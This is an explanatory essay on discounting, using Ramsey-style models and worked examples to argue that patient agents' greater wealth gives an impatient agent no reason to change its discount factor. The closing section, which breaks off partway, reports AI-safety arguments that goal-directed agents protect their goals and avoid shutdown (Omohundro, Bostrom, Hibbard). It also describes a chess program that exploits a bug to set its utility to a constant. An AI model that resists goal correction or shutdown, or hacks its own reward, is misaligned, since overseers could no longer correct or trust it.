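# Why the success of patient agents gives an impatient agent no reason to become patient

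## Discounting, patience and what counts as winning

Discounting the future means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. Anyone who saves, borrows or plans has to decide how much less, and people decide differently. In many economic models, the agents who discount least end up owning nearly everything. At the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) considered a society of undying families who discount at different rates, and found that it eventually splits into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

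The finding that patient agents end up with the money describes a population. By itself, it doesn't give an impatient agent a reason to become patient, because an agent's reasons depend on what that agent cares about. Deriving such a reason from the finding takes a further argument, which depends on what "winning" means and for whom.

### Two investors

Suppose Ida and Peter each start with $1 million, no other income, and an account that pays 5 per cent a year without risk. Both live indefinitely (or leave the money to heirs whose welfare they treat as their own). Both have logarithmic utility, which means a 10 per cent rise in spending adds as much to a rich person's utility as to a poor person's. They differ only in patience. Peter values a benefit next year at 97 per cent of the same benefit now, and Ida values it at 90 per cent.

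With logarithmic utility, the best plan for each is to spend a fixed share of wealth every year, equal to one minus that weight. So Ida spends 10 per cent of her wealth and Peter spends 3 per cent of his. In the first year she spends $100,000 and he spends $30,000. Her wealth then falls by 5.5 per cent a year (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945), while his rises by just under 2 per cent (0.97 × 1.05 = 1.0185). She outspends him for the first seventeen years. After fifty years he has about $2.5 million and she has about $59,000, or 2.3 per cent of their combined wealth. After a century her share is below 0.1 per cent.

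Ida made no arithmetic mistakes, and she could have calculated all of these figures on the first day. Did she have any reason that day to become more like Peter?

### The discount factor and the discount rate

An agent's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means the agent is more patient. Economists often express the same attitude as a discount rate, ρ, which is lower for more patient agents, where δ = 1/(1+ρ), or δ = e^(−ρ) in continuous time. Ida's rate is about 11.1 per cent a year and Peter's is about 3.1 per cent.

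Exponential discounting applies the same factor to every period, so that a benefit t periods away has the weight δ^t. An exponential discounter ranks plans by the sum

U = u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + … = Σ δ^t u(c_t)

where c_t is consumption in period t and u(c_t) is the utility it brings. This sum, taken with the discount factor that the agent has at present, is the agent's own objective. Small differences in δ compound into large ones:

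| Years away | Weight at δ = 0.90 (Ida) | Weight at δ = 0.97 (Peter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

Peter gives utility fifty years away about 42 times the weight that Ida gives it. His patience is not extreme. Ramsey illustrated discounting with a more patient rate, at which utility today counts for twice as much as the same utility a century later, so δ is about 0.993.

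The formula also explains the spending rule. If Ida holds back a dollar this year, she loses 1/c in utility, where c is her spending now. Next year she has $1.05 from it, which is worth 0.90 × 1.05/c′ to her today, where c′ is her spending next year. Her plan is best when these two amounts are equal, so each year she must spend 0.945 times what she spent the year before. The present value of that spending is ten times the first year's amount, so she can start by spending a tenth of her wealth.

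None of this gives δ normative force. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937 but called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between the model and welfare. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) likewise notes that the standard discount function follows neither from rationality nor from observed behaviour. So the formula describes what Ida is after, but by itself it can't show whether she is making a mistake.

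### Pure time preference and its lookalikes

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. This narrower attitude, caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, is usually called pure time preference. Ida and Peter differ only in their pure time preference.

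Risk can produce the same weights as impatience. The economist John Rae, whom Frederick and colleagues quote, wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", which he attributed to the hazards of their lives. A sailor who cares equally about every year he lives, but has a 10 per cent chance of drowning in each, will weight next year at 0.90 and the year after at 0.81, just as Ida does. If he takes a safe job ashore, his weights rise to nearly 1. Ida's remain at 0.90 and 0.81 even though her life is already safe.

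Expected growth is another reason to discount future goods, since someone who will be richer later gets less out of an extra dollar then. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the standard way of separating this reason from pure time preference, the Ramsey equation r = ρ + ηg. In this equation, r is the discount rate on goods, ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Among the published figures that Greaves collects, the French Lebègue report of 2005 has no pure time preference but still discounts goods at 4 per cent (growth of 2 per cent, η of 2). The Stern Review on climate change has a ρ of 0.1 per cent but discounts goods at a lower rate, 1.4 per cent. An agent can therefore discount goods at a high rate and still be perfectly impartial between times.

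Market interest is the easiest of these to confuse with impatience. Ramsey pointed out that anyone who can borrow or lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1+r) in a year, since he can swap one for the other. Strotz (1955) gave a similar warning in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In the example, Ida and Peter both discount *dollars* at 5 per cent because each has arranged a spending path that brings this about. Peter's low discount rate goes with rising spending (1.031 × 1.0185 = 1.05), and Ida's high one with falling spending (1.111 × 0.945 = 1.05). Both would give the same answer if offered a small trade between money now and money next year, so you couldn't infer δ from their answers.

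### Being patient and acting patiently

"Patient" can describe a preference, namely a high δ, or behaviour, such as saving a lot or holding out for a larger reward. Either can occur without the other.

Whether an agent builds up wealth depends on how the interest rate compares with its discount rate. In Ramsey's analysis, consumption rises over time when the interest rate is higher than the discount rate and falls towards subsistence when it is lower. If the return on Ida's account rises from 5 to 15 per cent, her wealth grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 a year, faster than Peter's did at 5 per cent. An onlooker would call her thrifty, though her δ is still 0.90. She may well also save part of a salary that stops in ten years, because even with her discounting, a destitute eleventh year is bad enough to be worth avoiding.

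*Myopia and Discounting* presents a model of perfectly patient agents who cannot see the future clearly. They estimate the value of later events from noisy mental simulations and sensibly adjust those estimates towards what is typical. As a result, they choose as if they discounted the future. If the noise grows in proportion to an event's distance, they appear to give an event t periods away a weight of 1/(1+αt), where α is a positive constant. With more experience of the matter or more time to think, they would forecast better and appear to discount less, though their preferences would stay the same.

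The advice to "be patient" could mean that Ida should save more or that she should become a patient agent. She has an excellent reason to save more if doing so would raise her own discounted sum, calculated with her current δ. That reason for patient behaviour leaves open whether she should become a patient agent, which would require a reason to replace her δ with a higher one.

### Agreement with one's later selves

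A common complaint about impatience is that it wrecks people's plans. Frederick and colleagues give the standard example of someone who may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. If he still discounts the same way a month from now, he will reverse the choice he makes today. This pattern, in which the discount rate is steep for short delays and gentler for long ones, is called hyperbolic discounting. A person who foresees its effects may pay to restrict his own later choices.

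An agent is time-consistent if it will still want to carry out the plan it now prefers when the time comes. Exponential discounters are time-consistent because the relative weight they give any two future years depends only on the gap between them, which does not change as the years approach. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so in 1957 one confirms the plan made in 1956. He also proved that, where weights depend only on distance from the present, only a constant discount rate makes an agent time-consistent.

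Ida discounts exponentially, so the complaint does not apply to her. In year thirty, with less than a fifth of her original fortune left, she will still spend a tenth of what remains each year, as she planned.

Ida's preferences stay consistent over time only if her discount factor stays constant. Frederick and colleagues observe that a person who discounts at one constant rate today and another tomorrow is time-inconsistent, even though each of the two selves is consistent on its own. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents in a formal model of step-by-step decisions. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) allows the whole discount function to change as the agent ages, using people who grow less short-sighted as its example. If Ida's δ rose to 0.97 next January, she would abandon her earlier plan and cut spending from 10 per cent of wealth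 to 3 per cent, so becoming patient would create a conflict between her earlier and later selves that did not exist before.

### Two measures of success

There are two ways to score how Ida has done. One is her share of wealth. An agent vanishes if its share tends to zero in the long run, and survives otherwise. By this measure Peter beats Ida completely.

The other is the value of her life by her own objective, the sum Σ δ^t u(c_t) with δ = 0.90. Her total can't be meaningfully compared with Peter's, because the two sums use different weights and have no common unit, but we can compare how different plans score on one person's sum. Suppose Ida had followed Peter's plan from the start, spending 3 per cent of her wealth a year. She would own half of everything for ever, but by her own objective she would be as badly off as if she had kept her own plan and lost 41 per cent of her fortune on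 the first day. If Peter had followed Ida's plan, his loss by his own objective would be equivalent to losing 70 per cent of his fortune.

Ida comes last when agents are ranked by share of wealth, even though she chooses the option with the highest discounted sum among those available to her. If she cared about her rank, or about the effects her money might have in a hundred years, her objective would include those concerns and her best plan would be different. But as described, she cares about her own consumption, mostly in the near future.

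### Reasons

A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, not an explanation of why someone did it. A reason by an agent's own aims, which philosophers also call an internal reason, counts in favour of an option because the option serves the agent's objective. One influential view holds that all reasons are internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) states this view as the claim that if there is a reason for someone to do something, she must have some desire that doing it would serve.

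Bernard Williams, the best-known defender of internal reasons, applied the idea to prudence. As Harrison and Craig (1998) explain in *Internal and external reasons*, he held that a person has a reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if she happens to have a prudent psychology. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, held instead that reason requires everyone to value all times equally. Many philosophers agree with him at least that some reasons do not depend on an agent's aims. Cohon, in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, starts from the shared view that desires and aims supply some reasons and asks whether there are any others.

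That dispute is separate from the question about Ida and Peter. If Sidgwick is right, Ida ought to weigh her fiftieth year as heavily as her first, even in a world where all patient investors go bankrupt. His argument does not depend on Peter's millions. Anyone who thinks the millions give Ida a reason to become patient has to show how they bear on something she wants.

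## What the models of long-run wealth show

Ida and Peter each had an account that paid 5 per cent whatever they did. In a whole economy, the return depends on how much capital people have saved, and Ramsey considered this case in the last two pages of his paper. He assumed that families live for ever and discount at different rates, that the amount of labour is fixed, and that the rate of interest falls as capital accumulates. Families whose discount rate is below the rate of interest raise their spending until they reach "bliss", his name for the highest utility that any income can bring. Those whose discount rate is above it cut back to subsistence. The economy can settle only when every family is at bliss or subsistence, apart from the few whose discount rate equals the interest rate.

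Ramsey described this resting point without proving that an economy would reach it, and economists came to call the claim Ramsey's conjecture.

### One household owns everything

Later models usually leave out bliss, so more consumption always adds to utility, and their result is starker. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied households that earn wages and can save but cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

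The most patient household keeps saving as long as the return on capital exceeds its discount rate. The return falls as capital accumulates, and the household stops saving when the return equals its discount rate. If this household discounts at 3 per cent, the return settles at 3 per cent. A household that discounts at 4 per cent would rather spend a dollar than earn 3 per cent on it, so it runs down any savings it has.

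An economy in a steady state can stay there, but showing that it gets there takes a further proof. In *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that an economy in continuous time (the form Ramsey had used), with finitely many households and no borrowing, has only one steady state and approaches it from any starting point. The most patient household owns the entire capital stock after some finite time, not just in the limit. This differs from Ida's case because a household with a wage can let its savings reach exactly zero, whereas Ida has only her savings to live on.

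Mitra and Sorger also proved that every equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other use of the economy's resources would give more total consumption at one time without giving less at another. This is weaker than saying that no two households could both gain from a deal. The 4 per cent household would borrow at 3.5 per cent, and the 3 per cent household would lend at that rate, but they cannot make this loan in the model.

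No household in these economies is making a mistake. Each has perfect foresight, so it knows the whole future path of wages and interest rates, and it chooses the plan with the highest discounted sum of utility that it can afford. The 4 per cent household knows from the first day that its plan will leave it with no capital, and it prefers that plan to any other it could afford.

### How the gap grows

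The mechanism is easiest to see in complete markets, where traders can buy or sell consumption at any date and in any state of the world. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models of such markets in which traders live for ever. Every equilibrium in these models is Pareto optimal, which means that no reallocation could make one trader better off by her own objective without making another worse off.

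Any allocation of this kind maximizes some weighted sum of the traders' discounted utilities. Let λ_i be the weight on trader i. At the maximum, an extra unit of consumption at date t must add the same amount to the weighted sum whichever trader gets it, so for any two traders i and j

λ_i · δ_i^t · p_i · u_i′(c_i) = λ_j · δ_j^t · p_j · u_j′(c_j)

where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption and p_i is the probability that trader i had assigned to the events that have in fact occurred by date t. If both traders have correct beliefs, p_i and p_j are equal and cancel. With logarithmic utility, u′(c) = 1/c, which leaves

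c_i / c_j = (λ_i / λ_j) · (δ_i / δ_j)^t

So every year the ratio of trader i's consumption to trader j's is multiplied by δ_i/δ_j. For Ida and Peter this factor is 0.90/0.97, or about 0.928. The interest rate doesn't appear in the formula because a higher rate raises the growth of both traders' consumption in the same proportion.

The planner's weights determine the initial ratio of Ida's consumption to Peter's, but not how fast it falls. A planner who gave Ida's utility a thousand times the weight of Peter's would start her off with a thousand times his consumption, but her share would still tend to zero. It would reach any given level about 92 years later than under equal weights. If someone guaranteed Ida a fixed share forever, she and Peter could both gain by trading some of her distant consumption for some of his consumption now.

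The outcome is the same for a wide class of utility functions, not just the logarithmic one, because the ratio of the impatient trader's marginal utility to the patient trader's still grows without limit. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total output is bounded, so the patient trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero, and the impatient trader's must rise to infinity. That happens only if her consumption goes to zero. The utility function does affect the speed: if both traders have η = 2 in the Ramsey equation instead of the logarithmic value of 1, the gap between the traders grows half as fast.

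### How long it takes

With logarithmic utility and complete markets, two traders' wealth diverges at the same rate as their consumption. Wealth here includes the present value of future earnings. If two traders start with equal wealth and their discount rates differ by d in continuous time, the less patient trader's share after t years is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(dt))

The share falls to 1 per cent when e^(dt) = 99. If the discount rates differ by one percentage point a year, this takes ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years.

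| Gap between discount rates | Years until the share is 10% | Years until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 1 point | 220 | 460 |
| 7.5 points (Ida and Peter) | 29 | 61 |

If the traders' discount rates differ by one percentage point, the less patient trader still has 27 per cent of the wealth after a century. Her share of consumption takes longer to fall than her share of wealth, because she spends a larger fraction of her wealth. If the two rates are 3 and 2 per cent, she outspends the more patient trader for about 40 years, and her share of consumption takes about 500 years to fall to 1 per cent.

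Ramsey thought that even a society in which everyone discounted at the same rate might need centuries to reach equilibrium, since "a great deal cannot be saved in a short time". A family's discount rate is unlikely to stay the same for that long. The theorems describe the long-run limit, so for modest differences in patience they give little guidance about who will be rich in fifty years.

### What the losers are left with

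Impatient households lose in all of the models, but what losing involves varies from model to model. Ramsey's improvident families end up at subsistence because he let them borrow until the interest on their debts left them just enough to stay alive. Becker's households can't borrow at all, so they keep their whole wage. In complete markets, where Truman Bewley proved a version of the conjecture in 1982, an impatient household can and does sell all of its future earnings in advance, and its consumption tends to zero while its wages go to its creditors.

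Suppose a hundred households work equally in an economy where wages make up two-thirds of income, and one household is slightly more patient than the rest. In Becker's steady state, the other ninety-nine own no capital but together consume 66 per cent of national income. In Bewley's economy, the same ninety-nine households, with the same discount rates, would end up consuming almost nothing. The outcomes differ because the models differ in how much of their future wages households can pledge.

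Growth further softens the outcome for the less patient trader. Suppose total consumption rises by 2 per cent a year for ever, and two traders with logarithmic utility have discount rates one percentage point apart. The less patient trader's share of consumption still tends to zero, but her consumption grows by at least 1 per cent a year. Blume and Easley warn that their results may fail in economies that grow too quickly. This example shows why, since they say that a trader vanishes when her consumption goes to zero, and here it keeps rising.

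### Where impatient households keep their wealth

The theorem may not hold when time moves in discrete periods and households can't borrow. Economists have constructed such an equilibrium in which the most patient household has no capital in infinitely many periods, and the economy consumes less than it could have. One way to rule out such cases is to assume that total income from capital rises whenever the capital stock does. Without this assumption, extra saving can lower the return on capital so much that capital owners as a group earn less.

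*Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews several other ways to restore the result. Kirill Borissov showed that the result holds if employers pay wages at the start of each period instead of the end. Others weakened the condition on capital income or allowed some borrowing. Since such a small change in timing can make the conjecture hold, and Mitra and Sorger need no such change in continuous time, the counterexamples seem to depend more on how economists divide up time than on patience.

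Incomplete markets are a more serious difficulty, because real people can't insure against most of what might happen to them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. They also showed that when markets are incomplete, traders' utility functions can matter too. For example, an impatient person who can't insure against losing her job may still save, and how much she saves depends on how much she fears a bad year.

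The models described so far also assume a fixed set of households that live forever. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new households keep arriving with no capital. In the long run, either only the most patient households own capital, as Ramsey expected, or some less patient households own capital too. The second outcome is possible because, with new households arriving, capital per head can hold steady only if the patient households already there keep growing richer. They will do that only while the return on capital exceeds their discount rate, and a return that high may also lead slightly less patient households to save. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from the first outcome to the second.

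Death has a similar effect if patience doesn't run in families. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop 1998) models an economy in which a fixed fraction of people die each year, and each leaves a fortune to an heir whose patience is drawn at random. People care only about their own lifetimes, so the risk of death adds to their impatience, as it did for the sailor. With a return of 5 per cent and a 2 per cent yearly chance of dying, a person builds up wealth only if her δ is above about 0.972. Peter's, at 0.97, is just too low. Patient people are richer on average, but an impatient heir may start with a large fortune, and the distribution of wealth settles down without one type holding all of it. Ramsey had already found that there was no division into classes if people cared nothing for their heirs, because everyone who saved also spent the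 money before dying.

Nancy Stokey and Robert Lucas avoided the one-owner result differently, by letting people become less patient as they grow richer. As Andolfatto and Redekop explain, an agent's overall utility in this model is a function W of the utility of consuming now and the value of everything that comes afterwards. With ordinary discounting, an extra unit of future value always adds δ to overall utility. Under what Lucas and Stokey call increasing impatience, it adds less the better the future already is. The poor then save, the rich spend down their fortunes, and agents with identical preferences end up equally wealthy. Andolfatto and Redekop find this hard to reconcile with the evidence, since they see no tendency for people to save less as they become wealthier. Still, the model shows that the one-owner result depends on δ staying the same at every level of wealth.

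### Patience as one trait among several

Even in the economies where patience helps, it can lose out to other advantages. The research on market selection began largely with beliefs. Economists including Milton Friedman argued that competition would take money away from those who acted on bad forecasts or failed to maximize profits. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a single survival index:

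s_i = ln δ_i − I_i

Here I_i, the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, measures how far her probabilities are from the true ones and equals zero when hers are correct. In a bounded economy with complete markets and independent, identically distributed shocks, any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes.

Suppose traders can bet on a fair coin once a year, and one of them is convinced that heads has a probability of 60 per cent. The relative entropy of his belief, measured against the true odds, is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. In the long run, this error hurts his share of wealth as much as a discount rate two points higher would. If he discounts at 1 per cent, he will eventually lose everything to a trader who discounts at 2 per cent and knows that the coin is fair.

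Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, adds a third component, relative risk aversion, to the index and reverses the signs, so the investor with the lowest index survives. Risk aversion matters here because the economy in this model grows. The Ramsey equation shows why in the simplest case, with steady growth and no uncertainty. An investor needs a return of at least ρ + ηg for her spending to grow as fast as the economy, where ρ is her discount rate, η is her relative risk aversion and g is the growth rate. The investor who requires the lowest return ends up with nearly all the wealth. If growth is 2 per cent, an investor with ρ = 1 per cent and η = 2 requires 5 per cent, while one with ρ = 2 per cent and η = 1 requires 4 per cent, so the wealth goes to the less patient investor. If growth stopped, ηg would be zero for both, and it would go to the more patient one.

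Yan also found that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently wrong beliefs to dominate the market. When investors differ only in their beliefs, the mistaken ones disappear in the limit, but the process is "excessively slow" in Yan's calibrations. An investor's wealth is therefore a poor guide to any single trait, including patience.

Learning speed is another such trait. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies asset markets in which investors use different learning methods. It measures each investor's regret, which is how much less her wealth grew than it would have under the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. An investor survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. Standard "no-regret" algorithms fail this test against a strong enough rival. Their regret can grow as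 slowly as the logarithm of time, which computer scientists usually count as a success. But if a Bayesian investor starts with a finite list of possible models that includes the true one, her expected regret stays constant, and she drives the algorithm out of the market.

The Bayesian loses her advantage if her list leaves out the true model or if she makes small random errors each time she updates. In either case, her regret grows in proportion to time, and an agent using the no-regret algorithm drives her out. So the same learning method can win or lose depending on what its user happened to know at the start.

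Selection can also work against agents who are doing what they set out to do. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize the expected discounted sum of their dividends will almost surely fail in finite time. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting for ever, and after long enough practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profits. The investors studied by Easley and colleagues, by contrast, aim to grow their own wealth, so a vanishing share of the market means that a rival has done better at what they were trying to do. This does not apply to Ida, because she was never trying to grow her wealth.

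## An impatient agent that foresees its own decline

With logarithmic utility and a fixed return, a little algebra is enough to calculate how well Ida would do, by her own objective, at any level of patience she might adopt.

### Scoring a plan

To keep the numbers small, let Ida and Peter each start with wealth of 1, meaning $1 million. An agent that saves a fraction s of its wealth every year at 5 per cent has wealth of (1.05s)^t after t years, and in year t it consumes

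c_t = (1 − s)(1.05s)^t

The utility of that year is the logarithm, ln(1 − s) + t·ln(1.05s). Multiplying by δ^t and adding up all the years gives the plan's score:

U = ln(1 − s)/(1 − δ) + δ·ln(1.05s)/(1 − δ)²

Saving more lowers the first term, because the agent spends a smaller share of its wealth each year, and raises the second, because wealth grows faster. The score peaks at s = δ, the rule Ida and Peter already follow. The rate of return doesn't change where the peak is. With a higher return, each saved dollar produces more, but the agent will also be richer later, so an extra dollar will be worth less to it. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel.

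Ida could also vary the fraction from year to year, perhaps by saving hard for a decade and then spending freely. To see that this wouldn't help, let x_t be any other path of consumption that she can afford. A logarithmic curve never rises above its tangent, so

ln x_t ≤ ln c_t + (x_t − c_t)/c_t

Under Ida's plan, δ^t/c_t equals 10/1.05^t. Multiplying the inequality by δ^t and adding up the years therefore gives

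Σ δ^t ln x_t ≤ Σ δ^t ln c_t + 10·Σ (x_t − c_t)/1.05^t

The last sum is the present value of the other path minus the present value of Ida's. Her plan uses up her whole fortune, so no path she can afford has a higher present value. The last sum therefore can't be positive, which means no plan of any kind scores higher than hers.

By Ida's objective, her own plan scores about −28.1 and Peter's scores about −33.4. The scores are negative because yearly consumption is well below $1 million, and only their differences matter. Cutting her consumption by a fraction L in every year would lower her score by −10·ln(1 − L), since her weights add to 10. Setting this equal to the 5.3-point gap between the plans gives L = 1 − e^(−0.53), the 41 per cent loss mentioned earlier.

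Peter's objective ranks the same two plans in the opposite order, scoring his own at about −97.1 and Ida's at about −137.7. His weights add up to 33.3, so the gap of 40.6 points corresponds to his loss of 70 per cent.

### Where the difference comes from

Ida spends more under her own plan than under Peter's for the first seventeen years and less in every year after that. By her objective, she gains 6.5 points from the extra early spending and loses 1.2 from the shortfall in all the later years combined. By Peter's objective, the early gain is 8.9 points and the later loss is 49.5. The two calculations use the same spending figures and differ only in the weights.

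All the years from the fiftieth on carry 0.90^50, or about 0.5 per cent, of the total weight in Ida's objective, compared with 22 per cent in Peter's. Peter is much richer than Ida in those years, but this reduces the advantage of her plan by about 0.17 points. The models of long-run wealth describe what happens in the limit, which is the part of the future that matters least to her choice.

The loss from copying another agent's saving rate has a simple formula. If Ida saves a fraction s instead of δ, her loss L satisfies

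−ln(1 − L) = ln((1 − δ)/(1 − s)) + (δ/(1 − δ))·ln(δ/s)

How bad Peter's plan would be for Ida doesn't depend on how rich it makes him, because the return on the account doesn't affect her loss. If the account paid 15 per cent, Peter would have about $236 million after fifty years instead of $2.5 million, and Ida would still lose 41 per cent by copying him.

Her wealth doesn't appear in the formula either, so Peter's plan never becomes better for her, however far her fortune falls. In year thirty she has about $183,000 left, and switching to his plan then would cost her 41 per cent of her remaining consumption, the same percentage as on the first day.

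She might still regret her plan. In year fifty she spends about $5,900, and if she no longer values her past consumption, she will wish she had saved more when she was rich. But Peter would also be better off in year fifty if he had spent nothing until then. Anyone who spends money today leaves less for a later self, so this kind of regret doesn't show that the impatient plan in particular is a mistake.

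### Why no new discount factor can do better

The result doesn't depend on logarithms. Suppose that Ida can choose her discount factor as well as her spending. Let V(a) be the value of a course of action a by her present objective, and let a* be the best course available to her. If she adopts a new factor δ′, she will go on to choose some course a′. But a′ was already available to her before the change, so

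V(a′) ≤ V(a*)

and she can't gain by changing. A new discount factor matters to Ida today only through what it would lead her to do, and it can't lead her to do anything better, by her present objective, than what she would do anyway.

The table shows the results of several changes she could make on the first day. The last column assumes that Peter keeps his δ of 0.97.

| Ida's new δ | Score by her present objective | Equivalent loss of consumption | Her share of joint wealth after 50 years |
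|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −31.8 | 31% | 0.007% |
| 0.85 | −29.2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 (no change) | −28.1 | none | 2.3% |
| 0.93 | −28.7 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.95 | −30.2 | 19% | 26% |
| 0.97 | −33.4 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.99 | −42.6 | 76% | 74% |

Her share of wealth rises with each row of the table, but her score is highest at the discount factor she already has. If she moved to 0.99, she would overtake Peter, but that would be the worst outcome in the table by her present objective.

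The argument applies equally to becoming less patient, so it gives Peter no reason to become more like Ida. It would also hold if impatient agents ended up rich instead.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that Ida will carry out a* if she keeps her discount factor. Exponential discounting guarantees this because it makes her time-consistent. An agent that expects its later selves to abandon the plan can't count on getting V(a*), and it might do better with different preferences.

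The argument also assumes that δ doesn't affect which plans are available or what each plan brings. This is reasonable for a small investor whose savings don't move the interest rate and whose discount factor nobody else can observe. The assumption would fail if, for example, a bank offered better terms to people who were patient by nature.

Finally, V must depend only on Ida's own consumption. If she wanted to be richer than Peter, or to be a patient person, changing her discount factor could directly serve that wish. If any of these assumptions fails, she may have a reason to become more patient, but it will come from the terms her partners offer or from her own wishes.

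A weaker assumption is that Ida can work out which plan is best. If she routinely miscalculated, she might end up better off by copying Peter, but only by luck, and correcting her calculations would help her more.

### Patient rivals and the price of borrowing

Peter has no direct effect on Ida. If he were removed from the example, her best plan and its score of −28.1 would stay the same. In a larger economy, patient people can affect her through prices, especially the interest rate, which their saving pushes down.

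Suppose this lowers the return on Ida's account from 5 to 3 per cent. Her score falls by 1.7 points, which is equivalent to losing 16 per cent of her consumption for ever. She lends her money, so competition from other lenders hurts her.

Suppose instead that she has no fortune but earns $50,000 a year for ever, paid at the start of each year, and can borrow against it. Her pay has a present value of $1.05 million at an interest rate of 5 per cent and about $1.72 million at 3 per cent. She spends a tenth of this value in the first year, so the lower rate raises that year's spending from $105,000 to about $172,000. After that, her spending falls by 7.3 per cent a year instead of 5.5 per cent, and more and more of her salary goes to her lenders. By her own objective, the lower rate still benefits her as much as a rise of more than a third in every year's consumption would at the higher rate.

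This second Ida ends up with almost nothing, like the impatient households in Bewley's economy, but her lenders' patience has made her better off.

In both cases, Ida's best plan is still to spend a tenth of her total wealth, including the value of any future pay, each year. The first Ida is a lender, so she has reason to wish there were fewer patient people to compete with, and the second is a borrower, so she has reason to wish there were more, but neither has a reason to become patient herself.

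### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

People can't easily adjust their own discount factors, but a computer program might be able to edit the code that specifies its goals. Writers on artificial intelligence have therefore studied what an agent would do with that ability, and most have concluded that it would keep its goals unchanged.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that any efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, will try to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the tendency to protect goals from changes goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes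 to them.

Bostrom restricts this to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will often revise its subgoals as it learns more. Spending a tenth of her wealth each year is a subgoal for Ida, and she should drop it if her circumstances change enough, but her discount factor is part of her final goal. Bostrom also allows exceptions, for example when others can see an agent's goals and will only deal with it if it has the right ones.

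In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, in line with Bostrom's conjecture. This is weaker than a rule that holds for every agent, but the bias doesn't depend on the desires being of a particular kind.

Discounting comes up explicitly in a proof by Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, a policy π chooses an act at each step and also chooses the policy that will take over at the next step. The value of a policy after a history h is

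v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the present step, γ is the agent's discount factor, a′ is the chosen act and π′ is the next policy. (The agent averages over what it might observe after acting.) The best policy, π*, picks whichever combination of act and successor has the highest value. Suppose that π* hands over to a different policy because doing so is strictly better. Then at some later point that successor must choose something better than π* would have chosen there. But π* makes the best choice at every point, so this is a contradiction.

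Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discount factor, γ. He assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. His proof is close to the general argument about Ida. He treats a change in γ as a change in what the agent will do later, which the agent values using its current γ.

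### Three ways of valuing a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Omohundro's conclusion holds for some maximizing agents but not others, depending on how the agent values its future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary act and either its next policy or its next utility function. It can make any such modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do. They compare three ways of calculating the value of a plan.

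| Type of agent | Judges later outcomes by | Predicts its later acts from | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy | encourages it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | discourages it |

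The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. It therefore does best by adopting a function that gives everything the maximum value of 1. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. After that, its score is perfect however it plays, so it has no reason to play well.

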